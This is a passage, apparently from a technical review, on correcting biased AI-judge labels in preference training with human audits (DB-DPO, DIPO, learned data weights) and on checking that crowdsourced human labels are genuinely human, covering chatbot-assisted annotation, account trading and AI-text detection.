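human average over the n audited pairs + λ × (judge's average over the N pairs − judge's average over the n audited pairs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is the covariance between human and judge labels, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's labels. Developers can estimate it from the data. In the example, the best value is 0.80 at 90% agreement and 0.30 at 68%.

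The table shows how many human labels each estimate is worth.

| Estimate | 90% agreement | 68% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 500 human labels alone | 500 | 500 |
| Basic correction | 1,130 | 360 |
| Tuned weight, 10,000 AI labels | 1,240 | 546 |
| Tuned weight, unlimited AI labels | 1,340 | 548 |

With large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the human labels alone. Tuning is riskier with very small audits because developers have to estimate λ from them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1/√(n−2), where n is the number of pairs in the audit. At 68% agreement the correlation is about 0.30, so an audit would need at least 14 pairs for tuning to help. This threshold is only a rough guide because preference labels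 aren't normally distributed.

The last row of the table matters more for a developer's budget. Once the judge has labelled 10,000 pairs, further AI labels add almost nothing, because the judge's disagreement with people limits the precision. Labelling all 10,500 pairs at a cent each costs $105. That replaces about 740 human labels, worth $740 at $1 each, if the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, but only about 46 if it agrees 68% of the time.

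### Correcting the training loss

A corrected average can show which of two models people prefer overall, but it doesn't say which individual labels are wrong. Training a policy requires a correction that depends on the responses. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, therefore apply the subtraction to the training loss. Their main method, debiased DPO (DB-DPO), has four steps:

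1. An AI judge labels a large set of pairs, and people label a smaller set.
2. The judge also labels the smaller set, so that every pair in it has both labels.
3. For any candidate policy, a program calculates the usual DPO loss on the large set. It then calculates the loss on the audited pairs twice, once with the judge's labels and once with the human ones, and subtracts the difference.
4. The developers train the policy to minimise the result.

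When the judge and the person agree on an audited pair, the two losses cancel. Suppose the judge chose A, the person chose B, and the policy's implicit reward is 1 point higher for A. As in the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the loss is 0.31 with the judge's label and 1.31 with the person's. The correction adds the person-label loss and subtracts the judge-label loss, which gives a penalty of 1. This penalty always equals the reward gap in favour of the judge's choice, and training can reduce it only by moving the policy towards the person's choice. With 500 audited pairs and 10,000 AI-labelled ones, each audited pair counts 20 times as much as an AI-labelled pair.

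The pressure doesn't weaken once the policy agrees with the person. A flexible policy could keep lowering its loss by memorising the audited disagreements and widening the gap on those pairs indefinitely. The theory excludes this by assuming that rewards are bounded. It also assumes that:

- human choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward that the policy can represent
- both sets of pairs use the same kinds of prompts
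- any response that can appear in the AI-labelled set can also appear in the human-labelled one.

Improving the judge helps even if it remains inaccurate. The bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one includes a term for human labels, which depends on the disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels. Cutting disagreement from 32% to 10% therefore reduces that term as much as collecting 3.2 times as many human labels.

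### Results against mixed labels

Xia and colleagues tested DB-DPO on three tasks: completing film reviews with positive sentiment, summarising Reddit posts, and replying to a single message. They deliberately biased the judges towards the response listed first, longer summaries, and text resembling the judge's own. The judges agreed with the trusted labels on 63% to 67% of pairs. By default, 20% of the training labels were trusted. The baseline was ordinary DPO, trained on a mix of both kinds of label without correction.

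| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels | DB-DPO | Trusted labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, gold reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

The figures are win rates against the starting model's text for film reviews and against responses from the original datasets for the other two tasks. DB-DPO closed about 30% to 55% of the gap to a policy trained only on trusted labels. On summaries, with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the evaluator, DB-DPO had a higher win rate with 10% trusted labels (73.4%) than ordinary DPO had with 30% (72.5%). The dialogue gains are less certain because each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.9 points and comes from a single trained policy.

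The trusted labels came from a gold reward model for film reviews and from Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks, so none were new human judgments. Haiku also evaluated the results. The gains were smaller under GPT-6 Luna, but they are better evidence that the correction generalises because Luna took no part in the training.

The main results also lack a policy trained on the trusted 20% alone, so they show that correcting the AI labels beats mixing them in uncorrected, but not that the AI labels were worth using. This omission matters because at 63% agreement, the basic correction of an average is less precise than ignoring the judge, and DB-DPO has no tuned weight to protect against that.

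A second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. During training, the current policy generates new responses, the judge compares them with the starting model's, and the audited pairs supply a correction. On summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% under Haiku but lowered it from 67.7% to 67.0% under GPT-6 Luna. A version with an extra term based only on trusted labels did better under both, reaching 75.8% and 72.2%. But that term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model, which may account for some of the gain.

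### Learning how much each label should count

Developers can learn which of a judge's labels to trust, rather than subtracting its bias. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* gives every training pair its own weight and adjusts it using a small set of trusted human comparisons, the target set. All the weights start at 1. A program trains the reward model and measures its loss on the target set. It then works backwards through the training steps to calculate how that loss would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more. The program reduces the weight of pairs that would have raised the loss, increases the weight of pairs that would have lowered it, and repeats the process.

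The researchers tried this on 45,000 votes from Arena visitors and 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which had matched Arena votes 68.1% of the time. The target set contained 3,000 votes on expert-level prompts. With equal weights, the human votes alone produced the best reward model, and adding the AI labels didn't improve it. With learned weights, the model trained on AI labels alone came much closer to the human-only model, and the combined model did better than either. Comparing the combined model with the human-only model is a fair test of whether the AI labels helped, because both used the target set. But the test set had only 547 pairs, so a small advantage would be uncertain.

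The clearest numerical gain came from human votes alone. The researchers trained on about 155,000 Arena votes and used a target set of 6,796 science, mathematics and coding comparisons from qualified annotators or checks of mathematical correctness. Learned weights cut the loss on similar held-out comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557. Guessing gives 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than chance. The probability that the reward model typically assigned to the correct choice rose from about 52% to 57%.

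Trusted comparisons can also be used directly as training data. In a test with 33,000 Arena votes, the best use of a fixed budget of trusted comparisons was to reserve 250 for setting the weights and train on the rest. This worked better than using all of them for either purpose.

Unlike subtraction, weighting can't learn the opposite of a wrong label, because a weight can't fall below zero. It can only ignore the label, so it depends on there being correct labels to select. The paper's theorem on biased labels assumes that half the training labels are correct, that the rest have a small systematic error, and that an idealised search can try every subset of a given size. Under these assumptions, even a handful of target examples is enough for the search to find a subset whose error approaches zero as the data grows, while ordinary training followed by fine-tuning keeps some of the bias. But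 if a judge favours flattery in every pair where flattery is an option, those pairs contain no correct subset.

Learning a separate weight for each of 155,000 pairs can also overfit a target set of 3,000. In one run, the first few adjustments improved the test loss, but later ones only improved the fit to the target set. A simpler rule, which calculates each weight from a numerical representation of the text, did about as well with only 4,609 parameters. Developers can apply it to new pairs without relearning the weights. A rule learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters.

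### What random auditing requires

The correction for an average assumes that audited pairs are typical of the rest, which isn't true of pairs chosen because the judge seems unsure. Suppose the judge is unsure about 2,000 of the 10,000 pairs, and its win rate for A is 20 points too high on those and 5 points too high on the other 8,000, for an average bias of 8 points. If people audit 400 of the unsure pairs and 100 of the others, the plain average of the differences between the judge's labels and theirs is 17 points. Subtracting 17 points instead of 8 from the judge's overall 70% gives a "corrected" estimate of 53% instead of 62%.

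Developers can correct this by reweighting if they know each pair's chance of selection. A doubtful pair with a 1 in 5 chance should count as five pairs, and a confident pair with a 1 in 80 chance should count as 80. The weighted average is then 8 points again. If nobody audits any confident pairs, reweighting cannot recover the bias on them.

But reweighting makes the correction less precise. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 30% of the doubtful pairs and 5% of the confident ones, which keeps overall agreement at 90%. The correction from the 400–100 split then has 76% more variance than one from a random audit of 500 pairs, because only 100 labeled pairs represent the 8,000 confident ones. Mozer recommends Neyman allocation, a 1934 rule that divides the labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its errors. Here, it assigns about 184 labels to the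 doubtful group and lowers the variance by 18% compared with a random audit. A developer who wants to measure bias should therefore put a much smaller share of the labels on doubtful pairs than one who wants to repair as many labels as possible.

The audited labels also can't be part of the judge's training data. If the judge has memorised them, it agrees with people on those pairs, and the measured bias is close to zero even if the judge is 8 points off everywhere else. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping. In their test on housing prices, it made confidence intervals too narrow, so they missed the true value too often. One remedy is to split the human labels into parts and measure the errors on each part with a judge trained only on the others.

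### When the responses change

An average correction can be precise and still be wrong for particular kinds of response. Suppose a judge overrates answers in plain paragraphs by 2 points and answers in tables by 14. An audit with equal numbers of each gives an average correction of 8. Subtracting 8 from both scores leaves the comparison biased by 12 points in favour of tables. Mozer proves that auditing more pairs doesn't reduce this error, because it only measures the same average more precisely. Using a separate correction for each group removes the error.

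The same thing happens when the groups are last month's responses and this month's. If the policy switches from writing paragraphs to writing tables, a 2-point correction measured on paragraphs leaves 12 points of bias in the new scores.

Both of Xia and colleagues' methods try to account for this by giving more weight to audited pairs that resemble the responses now being evaluated. In their summarisation test, the adjustment raised DB-DPO's win rate by only about half a point. DIPO also limits each weight to between 0.8 and 1.25, because extreme weights make the correction noisy. A limit of 1.25 would leave most of a large shift uncorrected. The earlier shift towards tables, for example, needed a weight of about 25. Loosening the limits slightly, to between 0.7 and 1.43, made the results worse.

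*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) offers a more detailed correction that adjusts a judge's probabilities for many overlapping groups at once, such as long answers or answers from the judge's own model family. The correction reduced bias even on groups that the researchers hadn't specified. Its guarantee covers only biases that the chosen representation of the responses can capture, so the correction could still miss bias on answers in an unfamiliar style.

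A correction can go out of date even if the responses stay the same. Mozer notes that companies often update their models without notice, so the judge that labelled the audited pairs may differ from the one that labels the rest. Changing the prompt can also shift a judge's labels. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepts or rejects answers after seeing a few labelled examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate for the same answers rose 29.5 points above the human consensus on one benchmark. An equal skew towards rejections had no such effect. The experiment didn't cover judges that compare two responses.

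### Correction over several generations

None of these studies repeats the correction over several generations, so there is still only theory on whether it prevents long-run drift. DIPO applies the correction at every training step, but always with the same human labels and within a single training run. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* relearns its weights in repeated passes over a fixed dataset.

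If each generation's reward model became the judge for the next, uncorrected bias would compound. In theory, a new human audit can prevent this when estimating a single average. The audit compares the current judge directly with people, so it measures the judge's entire bias, including any inherited from earlier judges. Subtracting that bias from the judge's average leaves an error that depends on the size of the latest audit, not on the number of generations before it.

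Reusing an old audit loses this protection because the current judge has probably learned from those human labels, directly or through an earlier model, and the policy no longer produces the responses they cover. Developers would need to audit a random sample of current responses in every generation and keep those labels out of the judge's training until they have measured its bias. If the judge and humans agree on 90% of responses, 500 human labels per generation would keep the margin of error for a single overall average below 3 percentage points. Correcting ten kinds of response separately, with the same precision for each, would take about 5,000 labels.

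## What counts as genuine human judgment

A human audit can correct an AI judge only if people really made the labels. In the earlier example, the judge picks response A in 70% of pairs and people pick it in 62%. Suppose a third of the supposedly human labels are copies of the judge's own. The copies always match the judge's labels, so the audit measures a bias of 5.3 points instead of 8, and the corrected estimate is 64.7% instead of 62%.

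Labels copied from an AI judge also reduce the actual share of human data. With a human share of 10%, a bias of b added in each round accumulates to a limit of 9b. If a third of the supposedly human labels secretly come from the AI judge, the true share is 6.7% and the limit rises to 14b.

Copying is only one way for a human label to go wrong. A label is genuine, for the purpose of training a reward model, if it passes three tests:

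- A person made the judgment and didn't delegate it to a model.
- The judgment was about the matter at hand, meaning the responses in front of the person and the question the developer wants answered.
- The person belongs to the population that the reward model should represent.

The population matters because a reward model estimates its preferences. Under the usual assumption, stated in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), the probability that A beats B is the share of the population that prefers A, and each label is a random draw from that population. A sincere label from someone outside that population can still skew the estimate.

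A label can meet one test of genuine human judgment and fail another. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a contractor who had rated responses for several AI companies and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A person made those choices, but they weren't judgments of which response was better. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar platforms. Someone outside Europe who buys a European account may judge every response carefully, but the developer will record the labels as a European's.

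### Four borderline cases

When a crowd worker pastes in a chatbot's answer, the result is synthetic data labeled as human. But a worker can consult a chatbot and still make the judgment, for example by asking it what a medical term means and then deciding alone which of two responses is clearer.

An editor's approval of an AI draft is harder to classify. It is good evidence that the draft is acceptable but poor evidence of what the editor would have written. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this difference in a labeling task. Five crowdworkers marked the themes in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Working unaided, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had given. When other workers saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them.

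The suggestions also changed the findings, and they didn't save time. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19. GPT-4's F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against the assisted labels. All five workers agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and up to 38% with it, so a developer who takes agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred the assisted labels.

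Some of the added labels may have been right, since people can easily overlook one of 20 possible themes. The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that help from language models made annotators more accurate, judged against the project's trusted human labels:

| Annotators | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| People with AI help | 87% | 77% |
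| People with AI help and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

AI help alone added six points on objective pairs and one on subjective pairs. The project's annotators also used AI tools, so the comparison may make the assisted ones look better than they are. The pattern still makes sense, because an assistant can look up whether a claim is true but not what a person likes. For preferences, developers would do better to collect the person's choice before showing them the model's.

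Someone who labelled a pair of responses ten years ago almost certainly did it without a chatbot. The label is still a genuine record of what that person thought of those responses, though today's policy probably produces different ones. Exposure to AI can also shift people's preferences. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants change users' opinions on the topic they are writing about, so an old label and a new one can both be genuine but record different preferences.

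The remaining case is an expert who disagrees with most users. Suppose 80% of users prefer a friendly answer that recommends a dangerous dose, and a pharmacist prefers the blunter, correct one. To learn which answer is safe, the developer needs judgments from people who can tell, and the users' votes are little evidence. The pharmacist's preference counts as just one user's vote on which answer is more pleasant to read. Averaging everyone's votes on "which is better?" answers neither question, but the developer could answer both by asking experts about safety and users about pleasantness.

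### AI use in paid annotation

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave an early warning in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that crowd workers may be submitting chatbot output. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 each to summarise medical abstracts. A classifier trained on human and ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts flagged 15 to 21 of the 46 summaries (33% to 46%, depending on the threshold) as machine-written. It flagged none of the five that workers had typed without pasting anything, which suggests few false alarms. But the sample was small, and the task was tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot.

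Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that in a later survey, nearly a third of about 800 users of Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, admitted using language models in some of their survey work.

In October 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues published much better evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the two by time. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of these people's 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over the period.

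This fits the higher figures better than it seems. Of the same 408 people, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, so a survey of whether people have ever done this will give a large number. 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and by the study's figures even they had help on only about one submission in 18.

The true rate could be higher, because about three-quarters of the participants also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers saw none of those conversations. It could also be lower, because people who use ChatGPT weekly probably rely on it more than the average worker does.

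At a copying rate of 1%, the audit described above would still find 7.9 of the judge's 8 points of bias. The rate could be higher in a small project, where a few heavy users might supply much of the data. The kind of help is also worrying for reward models, because in 55% of the assisted submissions ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. Workers also had little to lose, since researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. Where the visible instructions had banned AI, researchers paid for all 60 submissions that had a recorded payment decision.

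Research studies on Prolific are varied, while annotators for AI companies may do the same demanding task for weeks. There are reports of these annotators using AI, but no estimates of how often they do. Cox found several contractors who had lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for using AI, and one who said it happens "all the time". Mercor, a firm that hires such contractors, says it bans the practice and removes anyone it catches. These projects can involve more than ten thousand people, so the rate of AI use could be low even if many people are dismissed for it.

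Researchers who find AI text in their data don't always remove it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed AI text in it. Of these, 25 excluded at least some of it and six kept it without any special treatment. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill it in.

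Fully automated respondents seem to be rare so far. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for them among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. According to Sehgal and colleagues, the study found a rate of no more than 1% on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a dispute over a Prolific study with a similarly reassuring result. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI agents can get through survey checks, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test its detection tool. His objection is a fair reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence that the rate is higher.

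### AI-written text on the web

The web has changed much more. For the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on random samples of English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35% did.

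The 35% figure has limitations, though none would reduce it to a small number. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date that a program can read, and Pew Research Center notes that these aren't a random subset of the web. Pew counted every page that the detector scored 0.2 or higher on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), so the figure includes human drafts that a chatbot polished. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages saved before ChatGPT existed, presumably by mistake.

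A developer who treats every new page as human text may therefore have a real share closer to 65% than 100%. If all the AI text had the same repeated bias b, the earlier formula would give a long-run bias of about half of b. This is only a rough guide, because real AI text comes from many models with different flaws.

Choosing sources carefully helps keep AI text out of the data. In 2026, signs of AI appeared on about 10% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who kept only .edu and .gov pages would get mostly human text, but it would come largely from universities and governments and leave out most of the ways other people write.

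### What detection can do

Detectors look for patterns in text, but a preference label is a single click on A or B and contains no text. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, but Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended questions.

Detection is difficult even when the responses are written sentences. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took three surveys from before 2020, whose answers people must have written, and had AI agents imitate individual respondents. They set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of the humans. The best existing detectors caught 12% of the agents. The researchers' own method, which checks all of a respondent's answers together for signs such as unusually even length, caught 27.7%.

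Those rates are a poor basis for deleting data when AI use is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 respondents are AI agents. The new method would catch about 28 of them and wrongly flag 495 people, so 95% of the flagged respondents would be human. The wrongly flagged people would also tend to be those who answer fully and evenly, so removing them would bias the sample.

Detection works better on large collections, because random errors on single documents matter less. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that screens a collection before training. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how sharply the frequency of rarer phrases drops, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. It then calculates how much the collection differs from a reference sample of text written before AI use was widespread.

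A threshold meant to wrongly flag 5% of clean text flagged between 4.4% and 6.7% in tests on six kinds of text. The threshold has to come from a separate set of clean documents, because a simpler method that reused the reference sample gave error rates of up to 21%.

This shows that the calibration works, but not how well the program would do on a real corpus. The researchers built five of the six kinds of clean text from templates, with only 30 test documents of each kind. The most capable generator they tested had 135 million parameters. Removing suspicious text also carried a risk. In a test where 70% of the training text was synthetic, deleting the most suspicious 75% also removed clean documents, and the trained model's recall of eight facts fell from 100% to 75%.

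The standard accuracy measure may not reveal that a reward model was trained on contaminated labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted the labels of models with up to 2 billion parameters. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but measured accuracy barely changed.

For clicks, the most useful evidence is therefore how each annotator behaves over time. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers on OpenAI projects to look at overall patterns instead of using AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining signals about each worker across many studies, which suits this problem because 5% of workers cause most of it. Agreement with other annotators is a bad signal of human judgment, because people who copy the same chatbot agree with each other.

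### Provenance and old archives

Developers who collect their own labels can avoid much of this guesswork by recording each example's history, or provenance, as they go. A useful record would include the date, the annotator, the exact question, the model that wrote the responses and any AI suggestion the annotator saw. Developers could then give AI-assisted labels less weight, or leave them out of audits, without needing to detect them. The record can't prove who did the labeling, because annotator accounts are sometimes traded.

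For text that others wrote, the nearest equivalent is an archive from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, such as the early Common Crawl snapshots, which go back to 2008. The date the archive saved a page is better evidence than the date printed on it, because later edits to the page don't change the saved copy. Almost all the text in these archives is human-written, though they include some machine translation and automated spam.

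Archives of older human data also make it possible to detect synthetic data. *SynthSentry* needs old text as its reference sample, and Wang and colleagues needed old surveys to be sure which answers were human. For language models, an archive preserves an enormous amount of ordinary human writing, including rare words and subjects that recursive training tends to lose.

An archive of text written by 2022 has no accounts of later events and no later slang. It also lacks judgments of the responses that current models produce, so it is much more useful for keeping a generator close to human text than for keeping a reward model close to human preferences. Because the archive is fixed, each year it covers a smaller part of what people want to ask about. *SynthSentry*'s approach has the same weakness. It compares new text with old text, so as human writing changes, it may eventually flag human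 text for using contemporary language.

### Whose judgments to keep

Labels can all be genuine and still misrepresent people if developers discard the minority's labels. Suppose 80% of users prefer answers in tables, and the other 20%, many of whom use screen readers, prefer plain paragraphs. A reward model fitted to individual labels gives tables an advantage of 1.4 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. But developers often collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority vote. With five annotators per pair, tables win 94% of the majority votes, and the advantage doubles to 2.8 points.

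Keeping the individual labels preserves the size of the disagreement, but a policy trained hard on either reward model would still give everyone tables. To serve both groups, developers also need to know who gave each label so that the reward can depend on the user.

The number of people matters more than the number of labels. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random sample of 100 annotators has a 13% chance of including nobody from it, however many pairs each annotator labels. Developers would need about 96 members of the group to estimate, within 10 percentage points, how often it prefers tables. They would have to recruit these people deliberately, then give their labels less weight when estimating what users as a whole prefer.

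Some datasets keep disagreement on purpose. The 3,113 sentence pairs in Lail's experiment have 100 labels each. If a fifth of people hold a minority view, that view's share of 100 labels will usually fall between 12% and 28%, while five labels have a 33% chance of missing it altogether. At $1 per label, 100 labels would cost $100 per pair, which is realistic for a small audit set but not for training data.

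Some disagreement is carelessness and not worth keeping, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers evidence that a good part of it is informative. The researchers had 165 crowdworkers in the United States label texts. Two randomly chosen crowdworker labels for the same text were 10 percentage points more likely to differ when other human coders had also split on that text than when those coders had all agreed. So the crowdworkers disagreed more where the text really was ambiguous. But they were less reliable overall than language models, which agreed with the other human coders more often.

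Sometimes people have no settled preference to record. Wu asked people to compare unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped their choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many single labels are weak evidence of what the person would choose on another day. It doesn't prove that they had no preference, since people can forget a real but weak one within minutes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that such labels are skewed in a particular direction and so don't average out as pure noise would. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

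Removing annotators who answer inconsistently may not improve the data. If people from one group answer less consistently, perhaps because the instructions are in their second language, removing them also removes that group's views. A safer check is to show annotators some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, with the order of the responses reversed. If two people each repeat their own answer but differ from each other, they really disagree, and both labels belong in the data. One person giving two different answers is a reason to treat that pair as close to a tie.
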